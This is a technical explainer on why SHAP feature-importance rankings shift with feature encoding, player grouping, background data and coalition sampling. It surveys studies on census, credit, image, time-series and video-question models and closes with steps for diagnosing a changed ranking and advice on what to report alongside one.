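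Coding a two-category variable as two columns resembles copying a feature, because each column determines the other. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a smoking variable coded as "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no". An explanation may count not smoking twice as a reason for a person's low risk, once because "no" is 1 and once because "yes" is 0.

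In *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) considered a model with one continuous and one categorical variable. They proved that grouping the columns that encode the category gives the same Shapley value as leaving the category uncoded. Adding the columns' separate values generally gives a different result. They also calculated conditional Shapley values for a simulated model with one categorical and three continuous variables. For the same observation, the category's summed value had different signs under one-hot and dummy coding, and the sum often had the opposite sign to the uncoded variable's value.

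Under the marginal function, splitting a variable into separate columns can also produce rows that describe impossible people. Suppose a variable records which of three equally common cities a person lives in, with one column per city, and the background contains one resident of each. For a resident of Paris, six coalitions include some but not all of the three columns. Filling in the missing columns from each background row gives 18 rows, and eight of them describe someone who lives in two cities or in none. A column calculated from others causes the same problem. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two, and filled-in values almost always break that relation.

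The model's output on these impossible rows can determine a ranking. Suppose a model adds 3 for having a degree and another 12 for having a degree and living in Paris, and we compare a Paris resident who has a degree with a London resident who doesn't. The model might apply the Paris bonus whenever the Paris column is 1, or only when the London column is also 0. Both versions give the same prediction for every real person and differ only on rows where both city columns are 1.

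| How the model recognises Paris | City, columns summed | Degree | City as one player | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris column is 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Paris column is 1 and London column is 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 9 |

The second version is the running example with new labels. Summing ranks the city first in this version and second in the other, while treating the city as one player ranks it second in both.

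*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it a common misconception that adding up the columns' values gives the group value, and recommends Owen values, which do sum to it. By the dividend rule, though, the columns' values also sum to the group value if every joint effect between variables involves only two columns.

### Two tests on census income data

Seldon's *Handling categorical variables with KernelSHAP*, part of the documentation for its Alibi software, compares summing the Shapley values of a variable's columns with treating those columns as one group. It uses the Adult dataset, which records whether people earned more than $50,000. Dummy coding turns the dataset's 12 variables, eight of them categorical, into 49 columns. Seldon trained a logistic regression and explained 128 predictions using 100 background rows. Both approaches ranked all 12 variables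 in the same order, with marital status, education and capital gain at the top.

The agreement is weak evidence about other models. A logistic regression is additive on the log-odds scale, which the explanations used, so there were almost no joint effects for the two methods to divide differently. Some joint effects arise because the software averages probabilities over the background rows and then converts the average to log-odds. If it averaged log-odds instead, the two methods would agree exactly, apart from sampling error.

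The test also changed the share of possible coalitions that Kernel SHAP sampled. The default budget is 2,146 coalitions for 49 columns and 2,072 for 12 groups, which is about half of all coalitions for the groups but a tiny fraction for the columns. If the rankings had differed, it would have been unclear from this test whether the switch from columns to groups or the change in sampling was the cause.

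In the same example, race came last in both Kernel SHAP rankings but sixth by what Seldon calls the exact values. Seldon attributes the difference to the small background sample and approximation error. A more likely cause is that the two calculations use different references. The exact calculation multiplies each coefficient by the column's value without subtracting the column's background mean, which is equivalent to using a row of zeros as the reference. In the category columns, zeros represent the category that the coding left out.

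This matters for race because 89 of the 100 background rows are White. A White person's "White" column gets its full coefficient with the reference row of zeros, but only 11 percent of that coefficient under the marginal value function. Changing the value function can therefore explain much of the change in rank, even with the same players and no sampling error.

Amoukou and colleagues tested a model with more scope for joint effects. They trained a random forest on four categorical variables from the same dataset (marital status, type of employer, race and education). For each variable, they compared the sum of its columns' Shapley values with a single value computed for those columns as a group. The two methods ranked the variables differently for 10 percent of 5,000 randomly chosen people. For one person, education was important according to the sum but not according to the group value.

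Amoukou and colleagues used a tree algorithm that does not sample coalitions, so sampling error can't explain these changes. However, they also show that this algorithm can estimate coalition values badly, and its errors may affect the two measures differently. As written, their formula groups only one variable's columns at a time and leaves the others separate, so the four grouped values come from four different games. The 10 percent figure suggests that the choice matters for ordinary models, but it comes from one model with four variables.

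### Age bands and merged race categories

Analysts often replace exact ages with bands. Age is still one player, but its value is less precise. Hwang and colleagues studied the effect of banding using two datasets of people in Virginia from the 2018 American Community Survey. One has 46,144 people and eight features for predicting whether income exceeds $50,000. The other has 25,524 people and 16 features for predicting public health insurance. The researchers used boosted trees and coded each categorical feature as one-hot columns.

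In the first set of experiments, the team trained a new model for each version of the data. Age usually became more important as the age bands became narrower. On the income data, its rank shifted by as many as 20 places for some people. That data has only eight original features, so the ranking must have included separate category columns. Among people for whom age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places.

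These shifts reflect changes in both the data and the model. A model trained on broad age bands can't use exact ages, so a lower value for age may describe the new model accurately. The experiments also merged race into two or three categories. When the two categories were "Asian" and "everyone else", race had a lower average value and was the most important feature for far fewer people.

A second set of experiments comes closer to testing the explanation alone, because the team trained the models on the original data and changed only the data given to the explainer. This description conflicts with one passage in the paper, according to which the model is always trained on the transformed feature. In one example, the team divided age into 12 equal-width bands and replaced each person's age with the band's median. Age fell from first to fifth place for the person shown, with a new value of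 0.37. The original value is uncertain because the paper gives it as 0.99 in one place and −0.59 in another.

Replacing a person's age with the median of their age band leaves the model unchanged, but the explanation is then for a slightly different person. Suppose a linear model makes a prediction for a 22-year-old and the mean background age is 42. The Shapley value for age reflects a gap of 20 years. If the median of the person's band is 35, the calculation may be correct, but it explains the prediction for a 35-year-old. The gap shrinks to 7 years, and the value falls by about two thirds.

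Hwang and colleagues then tested how far someone could use this to hide a model's reliance on age. They imagined a company that prepares the data and an auditor who receives only the prepared data and the model. An optimisation program searched 300 sets of band boundaries for the one that pushed age furthest down the ranking. The chosen set had to keep fidelity, the share of explanations that still add up to the original decision, at least as high as bands of equal width did.

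The chosen bands mostly hid the importance of age better than equal-width bands did. Age also generally ranked lower with the chosen bands than with exact ages, though this difference shrank as the number of bands grew. Fidelity was lowest with two bands, at 88.6 percent for income and 94.4 percent for insurance, and rose to 94.6 and 97.4 percent with seven. On the insurance data, combining White and Black people into one category similarly hid the importance of race, bringing it close to zero with a fidelity of 98 percent.

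High fidelity gives the auditor little protection, because it requires only that the explanation point to the same decision, and the predicted probability can still change a good deal. If the auditor has only the altered rows, checking that the values sum to the model's output would not help either, because for those rows they do. The auditor needs the original rows, or the predictions the company actually used. Hwang and colleagues offer no technical defence, but recommend that audits also examine how the company prepared the data.

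### Images: tiles or regions

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so analysts usually choose superpixels as the players, such as square tiles or regions that follow object outlines. This choice affects the ranking even without sampling error. If a region worth 10 has no joint effects with the rest of the image, dividing it into four interchangeable tiles gives each tile 2.5, so an undivided region worth 6 then ranks first. This happens whether the model needs all four tiles or can recognise the object from any one of them.

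*Interpreting vision and language generative models with semantic visual priors* (Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues, 2023) compares tiles with regions taken from a model's own visual processing. The model answers questions about images in words, so the study measured how much the meaning of its answer changed when parts of the image were missing. For the answer "drinking", 12 tiles and 11 regions both gave credit to the area around a glass. The regions captured most of the glass as one player, while the grid split it among several tiles. Because the two divisions had nearly the same number of players, this difference comes mainly from the players' shapes.

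The team also showed explanations with 16, 64 and 256 tiles, each based on 2,048 coalitions. That number would cover every coalition of 11 regions, but it covers only 3 percent of the coalitions of 16 tiles and almost none of those for 64 or 256. The comparison therefore changes both the tiles and the sampling error. It illustrates the risk of making the grid finer without sampling more coalitions, but it can't show how much of the change would disappear if every coalition were evaluated.

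Such errors are easy to miss because running the calculation again reproduces them. Their method takes the coalitions with the highest kernel weights first instead of drawing at random. With 64 tiles, it includes all 128 coalitions that contain one tile or all but one, fewer than half of those that contain two or all but two, and none of any other size. Cafagna and colleagues found much smaller errors with this approach than with random sampling, but they tested budgets of one eighth to one half of all coalitions, a far larger share than here.

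Regions also differ in size, which could favour the larger ones. When Cafagna and colleagues adjusted the values for region size in 100 explanations, the ranking barely changed. Rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of a ranking and equals 1 for identical rankings, never fell below 0.9. The regions were not a strict partition, because they overlapped in 0.77 percent of the pixels on average. Assigning each overlap to only one region usually made little difference, but it visibly changed the explanation in one example, which the team chose for that reason.

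### Time series: how many segments?

A recording with thousands of time points needs similar grouping. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compared eight ways of dividing a series into segments, across several classifiers and datasets. The number of segments mattered more than the method of dividing them. Segments of equal length did as well as or better than the others, mostly because the other methods often produced nearly the same divisions while requiring more computation.

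One dataset was an exception, since some methods divided it into very uneven segments. Weighting each segment's value by its length improved the results in such cases. Adjusting for size hardly mattered for the image regions, but that study compared rankings before and after the adjustment, while the time-series study scored the quality of explanations. The time-series study's two scoring methods did not always agree, so the advantage of equal segments may depend partly on the score.

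More elaborate methods choose segments for their meaning. *ShapeX* (2025) learns shapelets, short patterns that help tell classes apart, and treats the matching stretches of the series as players. Such segments should be easier to interpret than equal slices. But the players may then differ between two series, or between two versions of the method, which makes the rankings harder to compare.

### Text and video: words and frames

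Language models divide text into tokens, which are often parts of words, so a long word may become several players. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, treated each whole word and each whole video frame as one player. They studied how six models answer multiple-choice questions about videos, and ranked three parts of the input: the video, the question and the possible answers. Instead of Kernel SHAP, they used another sampling method from the same software.

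The ranking depended on how they combined the values within each part. One measure added up the absolute values of all frames or words, and the other averaged them. For the model VideoLLaMA3 on 50 questions from the EgoSchema dataset, the shares were:

| Part of the input | Share by sum | Share by average |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Question | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Answers | 0.56 | 0.46 |

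The video ranks second by the sum and last by the average. The model received up to 180 frames, while the questions averaged about 24 words, so many small values can produce a large sum even if each frame matters little. Neither measure equals the video's group value, and both ignore signs, so positive and negative contributions can't cancel.

Sampling error may also inflate the video's sum, because random errors in 180 absolute values add up instead of cancelling. Every experiment used 5,000 coalitions, although the models received between 10 and 180 frames. Pollard and Wray chose 5,000 after a test on one of the models with only 10 frames. Comparing models therefore also changes the number of players and the accuracy of sampling.

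Another experiment in the paper measured accuracy with one whole part of the input hidden at a time. For VideoLLaMA3 on EgoSchema, accuracy was 70 percent with everything visible and fell by 48 percentage points without the answers, 26 without the video and 6 without the question, the same order as the ranking by sum. On another dataset, HD-EPIC, the sum also ranked the video above the question, but hiding the question lowered accuracy slightly more than hiding the video (7 points against 5), a difference of about one answer out of 60.

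Hiding the video, the question or the answers one at a time does not show what each part contributes in other combinations. Treating these three parts as the players would give each one a Shapley value and require only eight coalitions per question.

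## How can one tell whether a ranking is reliable, and why it moved?

An analyst can check a ranking by repeating the explanation and seeing which positions stay the same. Repetition only shows how the ranking responds to whatever changes between runs, and a ranking can come out the same every time and still be wrong. To find out why a ranking moved, the analyst has to change one thing at a time.

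### Five explanations of the same prediction

Hwang and colleagues, who ran the arrhythmia test with 278 features, did their main experiments on four smaller datasets: diabetes and income (8 features each), Give Me Some Credit, which concerns serious payment delinquency (10 features), and German Credit (16 features). They trained decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, a plain neural network and a transformer on each dataset. They then explained every test row five times with Kernel SHAP, treating each categorical variable as one player. They kept the model fixed and drew a new random sample of 100 background rows each time. The five runs give ten pairs of explanations to compare per row.

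The transformer's rankings changed as follows:

| Dataset | Two runs have different features in the top three | Two runs rank different features first | The five runs do not all agree on the first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the first two datasets, the changes mostly affected second and third place. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature itself was unreliable.

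The budget covered every coalition of these ten features, so the changes came from the background rows alone. Increasing the background to 1,600 rows reduced the share of comparisons in which the top three differed from 49 percent to 19 percent.

The German Credit results are harder to interpret because the budget covered only a small share of the coalitions. Hwang and colleagues found that the software's seed setting did not control which coalitions it sampled in this case, so they do not attribute all of the variation to the background.

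They also retrained the models with new seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than a new background did, while on the two large ones the background mattered more. A ranking that moves after retraining may correctly describe a model that has changed, so an analyst should rule out a change in the model before looking for faults in the explanation.

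A confident prediction can still have an unstable ranking. Predictions near 50 percent generally had less stable explanations than those above 90 or below 10 percent, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the confident predictions were sometimes less stable. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions for these confident predictions may be small and close together, so that slight changes reorder them.

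### Why the distances looked small

The same runs look stable or unstable depending on how one compares them. Hwang and colleagues used three measures.

The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the attributions. If two features exchange values of 0.050 and 0.048, they swap places in the ranking, but the distance is only 0.003.

The top-three Jaccard distance is 1 minus the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. It is 0 if the lists share all three features, 0.5 if they share two, 0.8 if they share one, and 1 if they share none. It ignores the order of features within each list.

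Rank-biased overlap, the measure from the image-region study, compares the top one, the top two and so on down the list:

$$(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^d, \qquad p = 1 - \frac1d.$$

Here $A_\ell$ is the share of the first $\ell$ features that both rankings have in common. With ten features, swapping first and second place lowers the score from 1 to 0.9, while swapping ninth and tenth lowers it by only 0.005.

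To judge whether a distance was large, the team compared it with distances between randomly generated explanations. For the two rank measures, they randomly drew two altered versions of the same ranking, where a version was less likely the more pairs of features it reversed. For the Euclidean distance, they randomly divided a total attribution of 0.4 among the features, giving most of it to a third of them.

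With 100 background rows, almost no Euclidean distance exceeded its reference level, but this is weak evidence of stability because the level is very lenient. For ten features, the formula gives a level of at least 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, the values from random backgrounds were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from the values for the full training data, so they would have had to be more than ten times as far off to exceed the reference level.

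The reference level for the top three is strict by comparison. It is below 0.5, the smallest possible distance between two different top-three sets, so any change in membership exceeds it. The contrast between the two measures therefore comes partly from how the team set the levels, which they describe as pragmatic yardsticks and not as statistical tests. The raw 42.9 percent does not depend on these levels and is easier to interpret.

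### Larger backgrounds and summarised backgrounds

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) had already found that small backgrounds make rankings unstable, in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*. They trained a neural network to predict deaths among 44,918 intensive-care admissions. They drew 100 random backgrounds of each size, from 100 to 1,000 rows, and used each background to rank the variables over 13,476 patients. They used DeepExplainer, a method for neural networks that does not sample coalitions, so coalition sampling cannot have caused the changes in ranking.

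The variance of the attributions fell by a factor of about 14 for age and 5 for heart rate when the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows. Theory predicts a factor of about 10. The rankings improved more slowly. Yuan and colleagues split each ranking into quarters and compared the quarters between runs:

| Measure, averaged over quarters | 100 rows | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Same variables in the same quarter (Jaccard similarity) | 0.868 | 0.924 |
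| Same neighbours in the same order (based on BLEU, a translation score) | 0.432 | 0.644 |

The second measure takes the fourth root of the share of matching neighbours, so a quarter with even one match scores at least about 0.67. With 100 rows, the second quarter averaged 0.269, so no pair of neighbours in that quarter matched in at least 60 percent of comparisons.

The top and bottom quarters of the rankings were more stable than the middle ones. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which players swap places when the gaps between them are small relative to the noise. The study covers only one dataset and one model. Its global rankings average over thousands of patients, so rankings for single patients were probably less stable.

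A background can also be stable without being representative of the training data. A common shortcut is to use *k*-means clustering to replace the training rows with a smaller number of weighted points. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those for the full training data in 89 percent of comparisons, compared with 6 percent when random rows were used as the background.

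A summarised background, like any other change of background, defines a different value function, though the calculation itself is still correct. Hwang and colleagues also report large differences for neural networks, but some of their sampled and full-background runs did not reproduce the same model output. The decision tree results are better evidence because they did not have that problem.

### Testing the top of a ranking

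Once the analyst has fixed the value function, background and players, a statistical test can show which positions the sampling error leaves in doubt. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Provably Stable Rankings with SHAP and LIME*, propose the following procedure:

1. Order the players by their estimated values and choose an acceptable error probability $\alpha$.
2. Divide the gap between first and second place by the standard error of that gap.
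3. If the result exceeds the critical value for a one-sided test at level $\alpha/2$, accept first place and test second against third in the same way.
4. Stop at the first test that fails. The number of tests passed is the number of verified ranks.

With enough samples, the verified ranks are all correct at once with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Each test uses level $\alpha/2$ because the analyst decides which player is ahead only after seeing the estimates. If two players are tied, either could lead by chance, which doubles the probability of a false result. The procedure needs no further correction for the number of tests because it stops at the first failure.

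For Kernel SHAP, the standard error of a gap includes the covariance of the two estimates:

$$s^2 = \operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_j) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\phi_i, \hat\phi_j).$$

Goldwasser and Hooker estimate these terms with a bootstrap. They resample the evaluated coalitions with replacement and solve the regression again, 250 times, without running the model again. If the analyst ranks by absolute size and the two values have opposite signs, the covariance term should have a plus sign, because the gap in size is then the sum of the two values.

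In the running example, $12x_1x_2x_3 + 3x_3$, the exact values are 4, 4 and 7. With 100 random coalition pairs, the earlier formula gives a standard error of 0.49 for the gap between $x_3$ and $x_1$. The gap of 3 is about six times as large, so $x_3$ will almost certainly pass the first test. The second test should fail because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are tied, so the procedure should correctly verify only one rank.

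A verified rank agrees with the exact ranking, but another run of the same size may still produce a different order. Both runs contain noise, so a test of whether a second run will agree must use a standard error $\sqrt2$ times as large. Passing that test takes about twice as many samples.

Goldwasser and Hooker tested the procedure on five datasets with 12 to 30 features, using the SHAP package's default coalition budget for Kernel SHAP. The observed error rates never exceeded the chosen level. At the 20 percent level, the highest was 17 percent. They also counted how many ranks the procedure verified for each of 250 predictions on the German Credit dataset. The median was one, rising to two at the 20 percent level, and the maximum was five. The data therefore support far fewer ranks than a typical chart of ten or twenty ordered features shows.

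An analyst who wants a fixed number of verified ranks must be careful about adding samples until the test passes, because repeated testing makes it more likely that a test passes by chance. RankSHAP, one of two solutions Goldwasser and Hooker offer, estimates each feature's Shapley value separately by adding features in random orders. When a test fails, it discards the old samples for the two features and draws a new set, whose size it calculates from the gap between their estimates.

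The other method, SPRT-SHAP, works with Kernel SHAP and keeps all earlier coalitions. Its sequential test allows for repeated checks, which makes it conservative. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it accepts an order only when the data are at least eight times as likely under the observed gap as under a tie. Using up to 50,000 samples, it could verify the top two or three features on most datasets. For the top five or seven, none of the tested rows passed often enough to count.

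A failed test does not show that two players are equal, because their values may be very close or the sample may be too small. The procedure takes the background, value function and players as given, so a passed test is not evidence that they were chosen well.

Global rankings are also distorted because they average absolute values over many rows, and noise makes absolute values larger. If a feature's exact value is zero in every row and its standard error is 0.05, its average absolute estimate will be about 0.04. It would rank above a feature with a precisely estimated value of 0.03. Sampling more coalitions for each row would correct this, but adding more rows would not. Goldwasser and Hooker acknowledge that their guarantee may fail for such rankings.

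### Finding the top four without ordering them

A lender that rejects an application may only need to name the main reasons, in any order. Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP@k*, designed a stopping rule for this purpose. It puts a confidence interval around every estimate and splits the features into the $k$ highest and the rest. It then finds the lowest lower limit $\alpha_h$ in the top group and the highest upper limit $\beta_\ell$ among the rest, and stops when

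$$\beta_\ell - \alpha_h \le \varepsilon.$$

Suppose that $k = 1$ and the estimates are $7 \pm 1$ for $x_3$ and $4 \pm 1$ for each of the other two. The lower limit for $x_3$ is 6, which is above the others' upper limit of 5, so sampling can stop. A simpler rule would continue until every interval was narrower than $\varepsilon$, even though $x_3$ already clearly ranks first.

The rule guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no selected feature has an exact value more than $\varepsilon$ below that of the true $k$th feature. A feature outside the true top $k$ can therefore still be selected if its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the $k$th feature's. The rule uses signed values, so it finds the largest contributions in one direction. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest applying it for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on to obtain an order, but they did not test this.

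They compared the rules on four credit datasets, with $k = 4$, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and $\delta$ set to one in a million. The table shows the average number of model runs that Kernel SHAP needed, alongside the number for an exact calculation, which takes one run per coalition because they used a single baseline row:

| Dataset | Features | All intervals narrow | SHAP@k rule | Exact calculation |
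|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 6,883 | 5,593 | 2,048 |
| UCI Credit | 15 | 34,336 | 7,275 | 32,768 |
| HELOC | 23 | 59,230 | 12,986 | about 8.4 million |
| German Credit | 61 | 221,114 | 27,632 | about $2 \times 10^{18}$ |

The rule reduced the computation by a factor of up to eight. The last column, which is not part of the paper's comparison, shows that with 11 features the exact calculation would have taken less computation than either rule. With more features, the rule needed several times the SHAP package's default number of samples, which suggests that the default is often too small to determine even which features are in the top four at this precision.

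The guarantee also has a gap, because Kariyappa and colleagues adjust the intervals for the number of features but not for checking them again after each new sample. Goldwasser and Hooker avoid this problem. The practical effect is probably slight when $\delta$ is as small as one in a million, but it could matter at a more ordinary level such as 5 percent.

### Removing the randomness from the coalitions

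In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues make repeated runs identical by reducing random sampling. They sort coalitions into layers, where layer $i$ contains all coalitions with $i$ features present or $i$ features missing. They fill the layers in order and sample at random only within the last, incomplete layer.

For 15 features and a budget of 1,200, the allocation is as follows:

| Layer | Coalitions in the layer | Kernel SHAP | Layer-by-layer method |
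|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 3 | 910 | 960 spread over layers 3 to 7 | 910 |
| 4 | 2,730 | | 50 |
| 5 to 7 | 28,886 | | 0 |

A budget of 30, 240 or 1,150 fills whole layers and leaves no randomness. The team explained ten rows from each of eight datasets 20 times, and every run at these budgets selected the same features. At budgets in between, the method was generally more stable than Kernel SHAP but not perfectly stable.

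Identical runs can all be wrong in the same way. When the regression uses only layer 1, Kelodjou and colleagues prove that each feature's value is the midpoint between what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last, plus an equal correction for every feature so that the total is right. Consider the model

$$12x_1x_2x_3 + 5x_4$$

with a row of ones and a baseline of zeros. The exact Shapley values are 4, 4, 4 and 5, so $x_4$ ranks first. The midpoints are 6, 6, 6 and 5. They sum to 23 instead of 17, so each feature loses 1.5, which leaves 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 3.5. The feature $x_4$ now ranks last, and it will do so in every run. If the model had a fifth feature that it ignored, that feature would get −1.2 every time.

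Kelodjou and colleagues compared the layer-1 values with exact Shapley values on five datasets. The average Kendall's τ ranged from 0.64 to 1.0, depending on the dataset and model. They describe the rankings as almost the same, which is fair for the best cases. The lowest average, 0.64, was for a random forest on credit-card data with 23 features, and it means that about 46 of the 253 feature pairs are in the wrong order. The magnitudes can be worse. For one support vector machine, the layer-1 values were on average slightly less accurate than giving every feature the same value.

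Complete layers are still useful when two people need to reproduce the same calculation. Changing the seed doesn't test their accuracy, because nothing is sampled at random, but an analyst can add the next layer and see whether the ranking changes.

### Finding the cause of a changed ranking

Suppose two explanations of one prediction rank the same groups differently. The following steps separate the effects of sampling, players and value function:

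1. Confirm that both explanations use the same model, row and output scale, and turn off automatic feature selection.
2. Choose one value function, save one set of background rows, and use them in every run.
3. Repeat the explanation with new coalition seeds, and check that the software really evaluates different coalitions. Any movement is sampling error.
4. Raise the budget until the order of interest settles, or evaluate every coalition if there are few enough features.
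5. Sort the features into a few groups and calculate the exact group values with the same background.
6. Add up the feature values within the same groups and compare the sums with the group values. Once sampling error is negligible, any difference comes from the choice of players.
7. Change the background or value function last, while keeping everything else fixed.

In the running example, group A contains $x_1$ and $x_2$, and group B contains $x_3$. One analyst reports that A leads by 9, while another reports that B leads by 3. Both used a baseline of zeros, but the first summed Kernel SHAP estimates from two coalition pairs, {1} with {2,3} and {2} with {1,3}, while the second calculated exact group values.

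| Calculation | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed estimate from two coalition pairs | 12 | 3 | +9 |
| Exact summed values | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| Exact group values | 6 | 9 | −3 |

The two reports differ by 12 points. Moving from exact group values to exact summed values accounts for 4 of them, and sampling error accounts for the other 8. The 4-point change reverses the ranking because it moves A's lead from −3 to +1. Sampling error only exaggerates that lead, so the two analysts would have disagreed even with a perfect estimate.

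Step 3 matters because a single run can hide the problem. The other two possible samples of two pairs both give 6 for A and 9 for B, a difference of −3. This matches the difference between the exact group values only because a sampling error of −4 happens to cancel the 4 points from regrouping. An analyst who drew one of these samples might conclude that grouping makes no difference. Repeating the run with new seeds would eventually produce the +9, and evaluating the third pair would give the correct +1.

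Changing the value function at the same time makes the causes harder to separate. Suppose the baseline becomes (1, 0, 0), so that $x_1$ already has its actual value. The exact differences between A and B are then:

| Players | Baseline (0, 0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features, then summed | +1 | −3 |
| Groups | −3 | −3 |

An explanation that uses summed values with the old baseline differs by 4 points from one that uses group values with the new baseline. Either change alone would produce all 4 points, so whichever change the analyst makes first appears to explain the full difference. No single division between the two causes is correct here, so it is more informative to show the results for all four combinations of value type and baseline.

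Real data often have too many features to compute each one's Shapley value exactly, so the analyst has to estimate the summed values from many sampled coalitions. The exact group values contain no coalition-sampling error, so the uncertainty in the comparison comes entirely from the sum. If the summed and group values differ by less than about two standard errors of the sum, the analyst cannot conclude that regrouping mattered.

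### What to report with a ranking

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that studies should report those assumptions together with the ranking. For a Shapley ranking, a reader who wants to reproduce or question it needs to know:

- the model version, the row, and whether the output is a probability, log-odds or something else
- the players, with the columns in each group, and whether the group scores are group values or summed values
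- the value function and the background data, including the number of rows and how the analyst chose them
- the coalition budget, the share of coalitions it covers, the sampling method, the software version and any limit on the number of features
- whether the ranking uses signed or absolute values, and whether it describes one row or an average over many
- the number of repeated runs, what changed between them, and which positions stayed the same

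Hwang and colleagues show what the last item might look like. They explained a transformer's prediction for one German Credit application five times. The model gave the application a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk.

| Feature | Median value | Range of values | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
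| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

A lender using any single run would have given the applicant three main reasons, but none of these features made the top three in at least four of the five runs. This case is unusually bad, since three features were that consistent for the median application in that dataset. A lender could name those three with some confidence, but for this applicant it should use a larger background set and sample more coalitions before giving any reasons.

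Repeated runs can take a long time. Explaining the 9,000 test rows of Give Me Some Credit once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days. An analyst without that much computing time can repeat the explanation for a few dozen rows, chosen at random or because a decision depends on them, and report how often their rankings changed. If two features repeatedly swap ranks, the ranking should show them as tied.
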